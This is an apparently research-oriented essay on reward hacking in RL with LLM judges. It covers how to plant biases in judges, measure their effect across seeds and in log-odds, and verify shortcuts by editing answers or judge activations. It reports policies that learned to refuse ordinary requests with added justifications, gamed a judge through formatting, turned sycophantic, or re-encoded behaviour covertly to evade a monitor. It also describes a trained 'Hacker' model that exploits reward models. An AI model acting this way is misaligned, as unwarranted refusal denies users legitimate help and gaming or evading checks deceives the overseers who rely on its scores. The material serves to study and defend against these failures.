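With the reasoning judges, the gold-standard scores also rose, slowly at first and then much faster after about 700 to 1,000 steps. When the researchers read the answers, they found that a Llama policy had learned to refuse ordinary requests and add text that made the refusals seem justified. The same strategy appeared throughout more than 100 answers, and the gold-standard judge gave such answers high scores.

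In a planting experiment, a base-judge run that stops at step 500 could miss a behaviour that appears at step 900, and the experimenter might then attribute that behaviour to the plant. A stronger judge may also wrongly score the behaviour as better quality, so someone should read a sample of answers from every run.

Policies trained on a 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge and a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge behaved very differently, which testing the judges beforehand would not have predicted. The non-reasoning judge agreed slightly more closely with the gold-standard judge, scoring 87.8 against 85.9 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement.

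Jinyan Su describes a more erratic case in *When the Judge Gets Played* (2026). Su was training four models on four mixtures of tasks, for 16 runs in total, and was not looking for reward hacking. In one run, a Qwen3-4B model trained only on factual questions, with GPT-4o checking its answers against the correct ones. Around step 400, its judged accuracy on a separate set of questions began to climb from about 5% to about 95%, which did not happen in any of the other 15 runs.

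In a later check on 150 questions, GPT-4o accepted 31% of the model's answers, but only 7% contained the correct answer. Su does not explain why 31% is so much lower than the peak in the training curve. GPT-4o gave nearly the same verdicts when it judged the same answers five more times, so random variation in its verdicts did not cause the gap between 31% and 7%. The model had started using headings, bullet points and sections labelled "Key context".

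GPT-4o also favored this style in the untrained model's answers. When Su had GPT-4o add similar formatting to them, the share judged correct rose from 5% to 17%, although the rewriting may also have corrected a few answers. The judge therefore probably had the same weakness in every run that used it, but only one policy exploited it heavily.

Of the 16 runs, four trained only on mathematics and did not use the judge, and each of the other 12 combined a different model and task mixture. Su did not repeat the unusual run, so nobody knows whether that combination would lead to hacking every time or only rarely. Su then switched to a simpler judge and hasn't seen the problem since, but that could be because the new judge is better or because the original event was rare.

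### Why one base-judge run is weak evidence

Suppose an experimenter had planted a preference for headings in Su's judge, then trained one policy with the altered judge and another with the original. If only the first policy started using headings, that would not prove the plant was the cause, because the original judge could have produced the same behaviour in another run.

Repeated runs show how large this problem can be. Wang trained the 0.5-billion-parameter policy against the Qwen judge four times. One run crossed Wang's threshold for heavy exploitation at step 119, and the other three never crossed it, including one that lasted 250 steps. With the OLMo judge, all four runs crossed it between steps 22 and 26. The threshold lies just above the level at which the Qwen runs settled, so small differences determined which of them crossed it. Any yes-or-no definition of exploitation can be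 this sensitive to small differences.

Results vary less between runs in some other settings. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), all five seeds led to the same kind of reward hacking, with average acceptance rising from 70% to 99% and correctness falling from 31% to 2%. An experimenter can't tell how much results vary in a given setting without repeating the run.

The table shows what different numbers of runs can establish. The middle column gives the highest underlying rate of the behaviour that is consistent, at the 95% level, with no base-judge run showing it. For n runs, that rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). The last column gives the chance that the runs showing the behaviour are exactly the planted runs, if the plant makes no difference and exactly half of all runs show the behaviour.

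| Runs with each judge | Highest rate consistent with no cases | Chance of a perfect but false separation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 50% |
| 3 | 63% | 5% |
| 5 | 45% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 26% | 0.0005% |

A single base-judge run that doesn't show the behaviour is very little evidence that the base judge lacks it. If all three planted-judge runs show the behaviour and none of the three base-judge runs do, that is reasonable evidence that the plant matters, but the base judge could still produce the behaviour fairly often by itself.

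Testing one policy on more prompts does not solve this, because even thousands of test answers give a precise measurement of that policy without showing how another policy trained on the same judge would have turned out.

The seeds should change only the random parts of training, such as the prompt order and the sampled answers. In the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, policies exploited one judge with all three seeds, but exploited the model that judge was built from with only one seed. Each seed also used a different starting policy, and these policies produced the exploitable patterns at different rates, so the variation between seeds reflects more than chance.

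A run may also show no hacking because it was too short. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reports no reward hacking in some of its short pilot runs, but warns that an agent that has learned almost nothing has no opportunity to hack. The base-judge runs should last as long as the main runs, and the experimenter should check that the policy's scores from the base judge rose.

### A minimum set for a small budget

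A reasonable minimum is the untrained policy, three main runs and three base-judge runs, with the same three seeds for both judges. This is a practical compromise, not an established standard.

If the behaviour appears in only some runs, the experimenter should add seeds before other variants. Once the results are consistent, the next variant should test the most likely remaining explanation. For a common feature such as confidence, a reversed run can help show whether a side effect follows the planted preference. If quality falls, a placebo run can show whether any bonus would have lowered it. If a side effect might depend on the judge's natural biases, a second base judge is more useful, though it needs runs both with and without the planted bias.

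When even six training runs are too many, the experimenter can have the planted and base judges each choose the best of many answers from the untrained policy. Zhou found that such selection can reproduce the gap between a judge's verdicts and the truth without any training. But the judges can only choose among answers the untrained policy already writes, so this method would probably miss a strategy like the one Liu and colleagues' policy developed after hundreds of training steps.

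## Calculating how much of a behaviour the planted bias caused

Suppose 20% of answers sound confident after the base-judge runs and 65% after the planted runs, a difference of 45 percentage points. If the base-judge runs had ended at 80%, the same bonus would have added only about 17 points. The plant's effect in percentage points therefore depends on the base-judge rate. A formula for the ideal trained policy explains why and suggests a better scale.

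### The ideal trained policy

In symbols, the earlier rule for the best possible policy under a drift penalty (measured as KL divergence) is:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(R/β)

Here x is the prompt, y is one possible answer, π_ref is the starting policy, π* is the ideal trained policy and R is the judge's score. β is the weight of the penalty, and a smaller β lets the score change the policy more.

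The formula is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) connects it to the Boltzmann distribution in physics and to earlier work in control theory. Some papers use exp(βR), so their β is 1 divided by the β used here.

### What a bonus does to a yes-or-no feature

The planted judge adds α points to every answer with the feature. For a single prompt, the odds of the feature are the total probability of answers that have it, divided by the total probability of answers that don't. Adding the bonus multiplies the weight of every answer in the first group by exp(α/β) and leaves the second group alone. Therefore:

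odds with the plant = odds without the plant × exp(α/β)

The natural biases don't appear separately because the odds without the planted bias already reflect them. With α at 0.5 and β at 0.25, the multiplier is exp(2), or about 7.4.

| Rate in the base-judge run | Odds | Odds with the plant | Rate with the plant | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.07 | 7% | 6 points |
| 20% | 0.25 | 1.85 | 65% | 45 points |
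| 80% | 4 | 29.6 | 97% | 17 points |

Taking the logarithm of the odds turns the multiplication into addition. The plant adds exactly 2 to the log-odds in every row, so runs are best compared on this scale. The scale also makes a reversed plant easier to interpret. Reversing the plant lowers a 20% rate to 3%, a drop of only 17 points, but the log-odds change by −2, which is equal and opposite to the plant's effect.

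*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses the same mathematics to derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from making a policy more sycophantic. This penalty amounts to a planted bias with a negative α. The paper's formula for the change in a yes-or-no feature's rate includes p(1 − p), where p is the rate before training. This product is largest at 50% and close to zero near 0% and 100%, where there is little room for a change in percentage points.

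### Splitting the change between the old preferences and the plant

In the ideal case, the final log-odds for a prompt are a sum of three parts:

final log-odds = untrained log-odds + base judge's contribution + α/β

The untrained policy gives the behaviour's starting level, and the base-judge run gives that level plus the effect of the judge's own biases. If confident answers make up 10% of the untrained policy's output, 20% after the base-judge run and 65% after the planted run, then in log-odds the base judge contributed 0.8 and the planted bias contributed 2.0, about 71% of the total change.

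If the plant's share were calculated in percentage points, it would depend on which cause was counted first, even with the same runs. Counting the base judge first gives it 10 points and the plant 45, so the plant's share is 82%. Counting the plant first gives it 35 points, from 10% to 45%, and leaves 20 for the base judge, so the plant's share is 64%.

Shares also become misleading when the two preferences oppose each other. If the base judge contributes −0.5 and the planted bias contributes +2.0, the planted bias's share of the 1.5 total is 133%. Reporting the two contributions without a share is clearer.

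Shapira and colleagues show that the base judge's contribution depends on the average of exp(R/β) among answers with the feature, compared with the average among those without. A few very high scores can dominate these averages, so the average score gap alone isn't enough to calculate the contribution. Suppose a natural bias adds 0.05 points on average and β is 0.25. If every answer with the feature gains 0.05 points, the bias multiplies the odds by 1.22. If one in ten gains 0.5 points and the rest gain nothing, it multiplies them by 1.64, assuming the gain is unrelated to the rest of the score. The planted contribution is simpler to calculate because every answer with the feature gets the same bonus.

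### Length and other quantities

Length has no odds, but a similar calculation works if the lengths of the answers to a prompt follow a normal distribution and each extra token earns a fixed number of points, a. The starting probability of length L is proportional to exp(−(L − μ)²/2σ²), where μ is the mean and σ is the standard deviation. Multiplying this by exp(aL/β) and completing the square gives another normal distribution with the same σ. Its mean has moved by σ²a/β. With a natural and a planted preference, the two slopes add:

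change in mean length = σ²(a_natural + a_planted)/β

Suppose the mean is 200 tokens, σ is 50 and β is 0.1, with a natural slope of 0.002 points per token and a planted slope of 0.004. The base-judge run then reaches 250 tokens and the planted run reaches 350. Of the planted run's 150 extra tokens, 50 come from the base judge's own bias and 100 from the planted bias.

The planted run alone gives only the sum of the natural slope and the planted effect, 0.006. A natural slope of 0.005 with a planted effect of 0.001 would produce the same 350 tokens, and so would a natural slope of −0.002 with a planted effect of 0.008. The experimenter may have intended a planted effect of 0.004, but if the judge applies the preference imperfectly, the base-judge run is needed to work out how much of the change the planted preference caused.

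Lamparth and colleagues give a version for several features at once, which also predicts spillover, where a preference for one feature shifts every feature correlated with it in the starting policy's answers. For example, suppose length and confidence have a correlation of 0.5, and a planted preference for confidence adds 0.1 points to the score per standard deviation of confidence. With the same σ and β, answers grow by 0.5 × 50 × 0.1/0.1 = 25 tokens, although the planted preference is only for confidence. The planted bias caused this growth, and comparing the planted and base-judge runs automatically counts it as part of that bias's effect.

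Assuming a fixed slope is less realistic than assuming a fixed bonus. For example, a base judge might reward extra length only up to 300 tokens. If the planted bias pushed most answers past that point, the judge's natural preference would have less effect than it had in the base-judge run, and the two contributions would no longer be additive.

### Where real training departs from the formulas

The actual effect can be much smaller than the formula predicts, as it was in the length penalty experiment by Lamparth and colleagues. They used a β of 0.02, and their strongest penalty (α) was 0.08 points per token, so the formula predicts that answers would shorten by 4σ² tokens. Even if answers to the same prompt had a standard deviation of only 10 tokens, that would be 400 tokens, about twice the length of a typical answer. The actual difference was 34 tokens, so α/β can't be relied on to predict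 the size of an effect.

One likely reason is that training stopped after 600 steps, well short of the optimum. Another is that methods like GRPO optimise substitutes that only approximate the quantity in the formula, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes.

GRPO's rescaling also affects the comparison between runs. Dividing scores by their standard deviation has the same effect on the ideal policy as multiplying β by that standard deviation, which the plant increases. Suppose the base scores in a group have a standard deviation of 0.2, and half of the answers earn a 0.5-point bonus unrelated to the base score. The standard deviation rises to 0.32. After rescaling, a natural preference worth 0.06 points counts for 0.30 in the base-judge run but 0.19 in the planted run. The difference between the runs includes this weakening of the natural bias, so it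 can understate the incentive that the bonus created.

Some training methods periodically replace the starting policy in the penalty with the current one. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that solving the problem k times, replacing the policy after each round, gives the same ideal policy as dividing β by k. With the figures above, two rounds would multiply the odds by 55 instead of 7.4. The runs with both judges therefore need to replace the policy on the same schedule.

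The odds formula holds for each prompt separately, and pooling prompts can hide most of the effect. For example, suppose that after the base-judge run, 5% of answers sound confident on half the prompts and 95% on the other half. The same bonus, which adds 2 to the log-odds on every prompt, raises these rates to 28% and 99%. The overall rate rises from 50% to 64%, a change of only 0.56 in log-odds.

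Natural biases can change direction between prompts. Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and had a language model write 64 answers to each that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, public reward models scored the agreeing answers higher on average. When the researchers selected the best-scoring of many answers, agreement rose on those questions and fell on the others. An average over all the questions would combine these opposite effects into one number.

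Finally, a policy may never discover the plant, as happened in two of the eight CHERRL combinations. If α/β were 10, the ideal policy would use a phrase in 69% of its answers even if the starting policy used it in only one answer in 10,000. But with 512 answers per training step, the phrase would at first appear only about once every 20 steps. If the policy never learns to use the phrase more often, the plant's measured effect is zero, even though the judge rewarded the phrase throughout training.

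Reweighting the starting policy's answers by exp(R/β) gives a rough estimate of what ideal training would produce, without running the training. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses this method to imitate training with a drift penalty. If the planted bonus is recorded, the same answers can be reweighted for the judge with the planted bias and the judge without it. If a trained policy is far from the estimate, training may have stopped early or the policy may not have learned the planted bias.

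The difference between the runs still measures what the planted bias did under that training procedure, and log-odds is still the better scale for yes-or-no features. But the experimenter cannot use a calculation in place of the base-judge run.

### Testing whether the plant depends on a natural bias

The two-by-two design with a neutralised judge can test this. The earlier invented example had a neutralised length bias and a planted preference for confident wording. The table adds the fourth case, the original judge with the planted preference. Log-odds are in brackets.

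| Judge | No plant | With plant | Effect of the plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40% (−0.41) | 76% (1.15) | 36 points (1.56) |
| Neutralised | 55% (0.20) | 85% (1.73) | 30 points (1.53) |

The interaction, also called a difference-in-differences, is the difference between the two effects in the last column. In percentage terms, the plant's effect seems 6 points larger with the original judge. But on the log-odds scale the interaction is only about 0.02, so there is no sign that the plant's effect depended on the length bias.

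Suppose instead that the original judge with the plant had produced 95% confident answers. The plant would then have multiplied the odds by about 28 with the original judge and by 4.6 with the neutralised one. In the ideal case, these two factors would be equal within a single prompt, because the plant multiplies the odds by exp(α/β) whatever else the judge prefers. An interaction on the log-odds scale therefore suggests that something outside the formula affected the result. For instance, the length bias may have produced longer answers early in training, giving the policy more chances to discover the bonus for confidence. The two preferences cause such an effect jointly, so the experimenter should report the plant's effect for each judge instead of dividing the interaction between the preferences.

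A combined effect larger than either separate effect is not enough to show an interaction. *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) found this mistake in audits of how language models treat people with several social identities. The researchers built 150 synthetic datasets in which identities had separate effects but no interactions, and tested 738 combinations in each. The usual criterion, that a combination should have a larger effect than each of its parts, produced an average of 66 false findings per dataset. Comparing each combination with the sum of its parts, with a statistical test designed for that comparison, produced an average of 0.09. When the researchers planted interactions of known size, their method found 84% of them, while the usual criterion found 32% even with an improved test.

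Interactions are also harder to measure than simple effects. With equally noisy runs, an interaction's standard error is about 1.4 times that of the plant's effect with one judge, because it is calculated from four averages instead of two. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) gives an example from peer review. Reviews written with the help of a language model rated papers higher than human reviews of the same papers did, by 0.340 points for papers also written with such help and by 0.244 for the others. The interaction, a difference of 0.096 points, would suggest favouritism, but the evidence is weak (p = 0.058).

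### How ceilings, floors and rounding create false interactions

Suppose a grader rates the confidence of each policy's answers from 1 to 5. With one judge, the planted bias raises the underlying confidence from 3.5 to 4.7. With another, it raises the underlying confidence from 4.5 to 5.7, but the grader can record at most 5. The measured effects are 1.2 and 0.5, although the actual increase was 1.2 both times.

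A floor in a judge's scores causes the same problem. *CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark of whether language models encourage one-sided emotional attachment, compares treatment conversations with control conversations. The researchers preregistered their tests and then repeated them with a second judge. The second judge almost never gave a score of 0, so the average control score rose from 0.289 to 1.207 and left less room for differences. The number of negative effects rose from 1 to 8 out of 24. Both Claude models, which had the lowest control scores with the first judge, showed negative effects on all three dimensions tested with the second. The ranking of the models barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.98 between judges. The researchers therefore rely on the ranking and treat the effect sizes as specific to the first judge.

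Rounding can create an interaction even in the middle of a scale. If an answer has an underlying score of 3.0 and two preferences each add 0.3 points, a judge that rounds to whole numbers will give it a 3 with either preference alone but a 4 with both. In the synthetic tests by Rahul and colleagues, rounding answers to a questionnaire scale made every method less reliable. Their own method is designed to report false findings in at most 5% of datasets, but it did so in 20%. The other published methods they compared did so in at least 73%.

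Judges that score on a short scale are especially prone to these problems. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* reports that their scores tend to bunch near the top and often tie. One of its remedies is to average the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. This gives a finer score than the single rating the judge prints.

If the scores have already been collected, a Tobit model can correct for some of the lost range. It treats a maximum score as "at least this much" and estimates the effect on an underlying scale with no limits. *The As-If Machine* (2026) used one to analyse people's attitudes to public policy. On a question where fewer than 1% of people chose the maximum, the estimated effect barely changed, from 0.12 to 0.13. In another study, the treatment raised the share of people at the maximum by 7 to 11 percentage points,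 and the Tobit estimates were higher than the ordinary ones. Counting the scores at each end of the scale is therefore a sensible first check. The correction assumes a particular shape for the hidden scores, usually a normal distribution, and it can't recover much if most scores are at the limit.

These corrections apply to the scale used to measure the finished policies, not to a ceiling on the judge's score during training. If a planted judge can't score above 1, an answer that the base judge scores at 0.9 can gain at most 0.1 points from a 0.3-point preference. The policy trains on that smaller gain, so the resulting interaction is real. Adding a recorded bonus after any cap avoids this interaction.

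Log-odds only partly solve the ceiling problem, because near 100% a few answers can change the estimate a lot. With 300 independent answers, the 95% margin is about ±0.24 in log-odds at a rate of 65%, but ±0.66 at 97%.

### Regression models for all the runs at once

A regression can estimate several effects together. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute developed a Bayesian version for AI judges in *Skewed Score* (2025), and *Quantifying Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (ICML 2026) presents the same approach. The regression estimates how each score depends on who graded the answer, which language model wrote it, and features such as length. Because it is Bayesian, it gives a range of plausible values for each effect instead of one best estimate.

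For scores from 1 to 10, Dubois and colleagues assume a hidden continuous score and estimate the cutpoints between adjacent ratings, so the step from 5 to 6 can differ in size from the step from 9 to 10. An interaction term between grader and language model can show whether a judge favours answers from its own model family. The statistical model can also include a separate length preference for each grader. When there are many graders, it treats their effects as draws from a common distribution, so the estimates for a grader with few scores also depend on the other graders' scores.

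The fitted model can also simulate scores with a bias removed. In one example, human and AI graders appeared to disagree strongly. Agreement was much higher after the researchers subtracted each grader's average leniency or strictness, so most of the disagreement was systematic rather than random. All the data in these examples are simulated, so they show how to interpret such a model but don't measure how biased real judges are.

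Nobody seems to have applied this approach to a planting experiment, but a suitable model for a yes-or-no feature would be:

log-odds = start + N·neutralised + P·plant + I·(neutralised × plant) + prompt + run

"Neutralised" and "plant" are 1 or 0 for each run. P is the plant's effect with the original judge, and P + I is its effect with the neutralised judge. The invented table above gives P = 1.56 and I = −0.02. The prompt term allows some prompts to get more confident answers than others, which avoids the pooling problem.

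*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that a regression can't estimate a judge's bias if every item has its own unrestricted effect and the biasing feature never varies within an item, because the item effects absorb the bias completely. The same would happen here if every run had an unrestricted effect, because the planted bias is either present or absent for the whole run. The experimenter should instead assume that run effects come from a common distribution and estimate its spread from repeated runs, since one run per judge gives no information about that spread.

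Dubois and colleagues suggest choosing a range around zero within which an effect is too small to matter, for example −0.18 to 0.18 in log-odds. At a rate of 50%, that is a change of less than 5 percentage points. If the whole interval for P lies inside the range, the experimenter can say that the plant had practically no effect on the feature. An interval that includes zero but extends beyond the range doesn't justify that conclusion.

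### Intervals over training runs

The interval for the planted bias's effect has to reflect how much the result would vary if the experimenter repeated the training. The invented runs below use three seeds for each judge.

| Seed | Base judge | Planted judge | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 65% | 2.01 |
| 2 | 16% | 50% | 1.66 |
| 3 | 25% | 76% | 2.25 |

With 1,000 independent test answers per policy, the first seed gives a difference of 2.01 ± 0.20. That margin reflects only the variation from the choice of test answers. Treating the three seeds' differences as the data gives an average of 1.97 and a 95% interval from 1.23 to 2.71, which is more than three times as wide. The planted bias could therefore multiply the odds of the behaviour by anywhere from about 3 to 15.

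The calculation pairs runs that share a seed, which helps only if a seed that produces a high rate with one judge tends to do so with the other. Without pairing, a standard interval for the same six runs is about 0.9 to 3.0. The experimenter should choose the method before seeing the results.

More training runs would narrow either interval. If the paired differences still have a standard deviation of 0.3, the margin falls from about ±0.75 with three seeds to ±0.37 with five and ±0.21 with ten. More runs are still needed with a Bayesian model, because with only three per judge, its interval depends heavily on the prior the experimenter chose for the spread between runs. The experimenter can refit the model with a wider prior to check whether the conclusion still holds.

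## Removing one preference at a time to test what a behaviour depends on

Comparing planted runs with base-judge runs shows how much the plant changed a behaviour, but not which features of the answers earned the points. If confidence and length grow together, both increases are attributed to the plant, whether or not the judge rewarded the extra length. Ablation, which means removing one thing and measuring what changes, can help identify the rewarded features. The experimenter can edit the answers, rescore them with a different judge, switch off the planted bonus, or suppress a feature inside the judge.

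### Editing the feature out and rescoring

The experimenter takes answers from the planted policy, has a language model rewrite them without confident wording, and scores both versions with both judges. The invented figures below are for a planted bonus of 0.5 points.

| | Base judge | Planted judge |
|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Confident wording removed | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Cost of removal | 0.10 | 0.60 |

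The base judge's own preference accounts for 0.1 points of the cost under either judge, so the other 0.5 belongs to the plant. Other results would mean different things:

| Cost, base judge | Cost, planted judge | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | Only the plant rewards the feature |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | The plant doesn't reward the feature in the form this policy uses |
| −0.2 | 0.3 | The base judge penalises the feature, and the plant outweighs the penalty |
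| 0 | 0 | Neither judge rewards the feature, so it may be spillover or an effect of training in general |

When the bonus is recorded, the difference between the two score drops is α times the decrease in the share of answers that trigger the check. If a fifth of the rewrites still trigger it, the difference is 0.4 instead of 0.5. The test is more informative for a bias planted in a rubric or in a reward model's training data, where the size of the bonus isn't known in advance.

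A rewrite can also make the answer worse, for example by deleting a correct claim along with the confident phrase. This increases the score drop under both judges. The extra drop largely cancels out of the plant's 0.5 points but remains in the base judge's 0.1, so the experimenter could mistake lost quality for a natural bias.

The edit is also worth running in the other direction, by adding confident wording to answers from the base-judge runs. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests proposed explanations of a reward model's preferences in both directions, adding the proposed feature to the lower-scoring answer of a pair and removing it from the higher-scoring one. For the most successful combination of explainer and reward model, 65% of explanations passed the addition test and 59% passed the removal test, but only 48% passed both. Across all the methods and reward models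 compared, the share passing both ranged from 19% to 48%.

### Discovering a shortcut and verifying it

An auditor who notices that high-scoring answers often contain a certain phrase has found a correlation, which makes the phrase a candidate. Showing that the judge depends on the phrase takes an intervention. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, separate these two stages for text classifiers. Their main task was to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. The method has three steps:

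1. A language model proposes surface patterns, such as a negation in the second sentence, and writes each one as a short program that can detect it. Removing duplicates and faulty programs cut 625 candidates to 172.
2. A statistical test finds patterns associated with a particular label and repeats the test on separate data. This step, which also ranks the patterns that pass, reduced the 172 to 10.
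3. A language model edits examples to remove a pattern without changing the correct label. The researchers then measure how much the classifier's probability for the associated label falls.

All ten patterns had passed the statistical tests, but the edits verified only nine for a BERT classifier and six for a RoBERTa classifier. Both classifiers had learned from the same dataset, so the data alone could not show which patterns each one used.

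The pattern with the strongest association, an odds ratio of 10, failed verification on both classifiers, but there may have been too few examples to confirm the effect. The pattern occurred in only 1% of contradictions, and removing it lowered the probability by 7.4 percentage points on average, about as much as removing some of the verified patterns did.

On two sets of reviews to be classified as positive or negative, words such as "awesome" had odds ratios of around 5, yet none of the 13 patterns tested passed verification. An edit that keeps a review positive will often replace one positive word with another, so this result shows only that the classifier didn't depend on those particular words. It may still have depended on positive language in general.

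The edits were mostly sound. In a check of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept the correct label.

Ravuru and Srivastava also searched a reward-model benchmark for patterns and found an odds ratio of 161 for apologetic refusals in its safety questions. They did not test a reward model on edited answers, so this pattern remains a candidate bias. An auditor who checked only which phrases appear in high-scoring answers would also have found only candidates.

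### Why a share of the reward is not a share of the behaviour

In the invented example, the plant supplies 0.5 of the 0.6 points that confident wording earns, or 83%. It would be a mistake to conclude that the plant caused 83% of the policy's confidence. Consider three policies that all end up giving confident answers 85% of the time:

- One already did so before training.
- One would have reached 85% with the base judge alone.
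- One reached 85% only because of the plant.

Rescoring could give score drops of 0.1 and 0.6 for all three, because it measures what the judges reward in the finished answers, not how the policy learned to write them. Training depended on score differences between earlier answers, which may have been quite different from the finished ones. A judge can also reward a feature that the policy never learns to use, because too few of its answers during training contain it.

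We therefore need both the edit test and the comparison of runs. If confidence rises only in the planted runs and the planted judge rewards it much more than the unplanted judge does, the plant probably caused the rise directly. If length also rises only in the planted runs, but removing the extra length doesn't lower the score from either judge, the plant probably caused the growth through spillover.

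### Rescoring with an unrelated judge

The base judge gives answers 0.1 points more for confident wording. An unrelated judge, from a different model family and without the planted bias, can help explain why. If removing the wording doesn't lower the unrelated judge's scores, the preference may be the base judge's own quirk. If it lowers them by a similar amount, confident wording may really improve these answers, or the two judges may share a bias. Only known answers or careful human ratings can separate these two explanations.

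The unrelated judge also has its own biases. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining reward models, includes a comparison of two of them, Skywork and ArmoRM. Skywork penalised confident wording (an effect of −2.08 standard deviations), while ArmoRM rewarded it (+2.40). They also scored formatting differently. Each figure comes from only two pairs of answers, so even the directions are uncertain.

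If the directions are right, averaging these two judges would make confidence seem to have almost no effect on scores, although it affects the scores from each judge. An experimenter who uses several judges should report the effect on each judge's scores separately, in standard deviations if their scales differ.

### Switching off the bonus and continuing training

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in model evaluation, recommends that reports of reward hacking state whether the behaviour persists after the loophole is closed. In a planting experiment, the test is to set α to zero and continue training the planted policy on the base judge. No published planting experiment seems to have included this test, so the expected results below come from the theory of the ideal policy and from how GRPO works.

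Ideally, the policy should end up behaving like those from the base-judge runs, because it now has the same judge and the same starting policy in the drift penalty. If 65% of answers were confident with the plant and 20% in the base-judge runs, the rate should fall back to about 20%. The experimenter also needs a second copy of the planted policy, trained for the same number of extra steps with the bonus still on. If confidence falls only in the copy without the bonus, the bonus was sustaining it.

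Persistence is harder to interpret, because a behaviour can outlast its reward for several reasons:

- **Nothing discourages it.** Removing a bonus is not the same as adding a penalty. If the base judge is indifferent to a phrase, only the drift penalty pulls the policy back towards its old habits, and that pull may be weak. It can disappear almost entirely if the training method keeps replacing the starting policy in the penalty with the current one.
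- **The policy no longer produces alternatives.** If 99% of answers contain the phrase, few groups include an answer without it for GRPO to reinforce.
- **The base judge rewards it too.** A policy might never have discovered a rare phrase without the plant, but once it has, a small natural preference could be enough to maintain it. The plant then caused the behaviour to appear, and the natural bias keeps it going.

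A behaviour that persists could still have come from the plant. The edit test can help tell whether it did, because it shows whether the base judge rewards the phrase.

Reversing the bonus would reduce the behaviour faster, but the policy might learn to express it in a way that the check misses. Lamparth and colleagues cite a case of covert re-encoding under a monitor, reported by Farquhar and colleagues. Someone should read the answers before concluding that the behaviour has gone.

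### Suppressing a feature inside the judge

The experimenter can also alter the judge's activations during scoring and leave the answers unchanged. The most detailed study of this kind, *Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), examined natural biases in language models that score answers from 1 to 10.

They began with 4,500 questions from nine benchmarks and one ordinary answer to each. For each of seven biases, they made two versions of every answer, one meant to raise the score and one meant to lower it. For four of the biases, they only added a note, for example that most reviewers had found the answer helpful or unhelpful. For the other three, they inserted citations or "citation needed" marks, changed the length, or changed the tone.

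To check that the changes had not affected quality, people compared 250 pairs for each of six biases on a 5-point scale, where 3 meant equally good. The average ratings were all between 2.94 and 3.04.

With Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, a note about unfavourable reviews lowered the average score by 1.56 points, as intended, but a note about favourable reviews, which was meant to raise the score, also lowered it, by 0.46 points. This is another reason to test edits in both directions.

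To find a direction for each bias, Xu and colleagues kept the pairs in which the score had moved at least two points the expected way. They recorded the judge's activations for both versions and summarised the differences as a single direction. Adding this direction to the activations for an ordinary answer made the judge score it as if the cue were there. The table shows how far scores moved, in points, when the researchers added different directions at the same strength.

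| Cue being imitated | Its own direction | Directions from other biases, average | Random directions, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfavourable reviews | 3.43 | 1.38 | 0.31 |
| Author from a disliked group | 2.65 | 1.04 | 0.28 |
| Unreviewed draft | 1.13 | 0.51 | 0.18 |

Another bias's direction had less than half the effect of the correct direction, but about three to four times the effect of a random one. The biases therefore overlap in the judge's activations but are not identical.

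Subtracting a direction from the activations for a biased answer undid 52% to 62% of the shift in scores for the three biases tested, and 45% to 54% on examples not used to find the direction. This only partly restored the judge's original ranking of the answers, with rank correlations between 0.67 and 0.83. One reason may be that each bias occupies several dimensions. The largest single direction captured 39% to 47% of the variation between pairs, while five captured 83% to 89%.

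For comparison, having a language model rewrite the answers to remove the cue undid only 9% to 15% of the shift. The comparison was meant to reflect ordinary use, where nobody knows which cue is present. An experimenter who planted a preference for a known phrase can delete the phrase, so this result doesn't show that activation edits are better for planting experiments.

An activation edit that suppresses a direction inside the judge can't remove a recorded bonus, because the bonus is outside the judge's network. If the plant is inside the judge but concerns a feature the base judge already favours, one direction may carry both the planted and the original preference. For example, removing confident wording might lower the score by 0.6 points before that direction is suppressed and have no effect afterwards. This would show that the judge's preference depends on the direction, but not how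 much of the preference was planted.

### When linked features cannot be removed singly

Length and sycophancy seem to be closely linked inside some reward models. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained one model, the Hacker, to exploit a reward model, and a second, the Auditor, to detect exploits from the reward model's activations. They then trained policies, lowering the reward for any answer the Auditor classified as an exploit.

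Detection was measured by AUC, the chance that the Auditor rates a random genuine answer as more genuine than a random exploit, where 0.5 is guessing. Auditors scored 0.79 to 0.84 on the kind of exploit they had trained on. Those trained on sycophancy and tested on length, or the reverse, still scored 0.75 to 0.77. Those trained on cheating in coding tasks and tested on other exploits, or the reverse, scored only 0.55 to 0.62.

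The effects on policies followed the same pattern. An Auditor trained only on sycophancy cut average answer length from 347 tokens to 178, while one trained on length cut it to 162. An Auditor trained only on length also reduced sycophancy from 72% to 42%.

These results suggest that length and sycophancy exploits occupy overlapping but not identical regions of the reward model's activations. Part of the overlap may come from the Hacker's style, which an Auditor could be recognising because the exploits came from the Hacker and the genuine answers came from a preference dataset.

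The overlap between length and sycophancy makes it hard to remove only one of them. If an experimenter suppresses length in the activations and sycophancy also falls, that doesn't show that the sycophancy depended on a reward for length, because the intervention may have suppressed both directly. A penalty on length could instead increase sycophancy, because the sycophantic answers in Lamparth and colleagues' Reddit data tended to be shorter.

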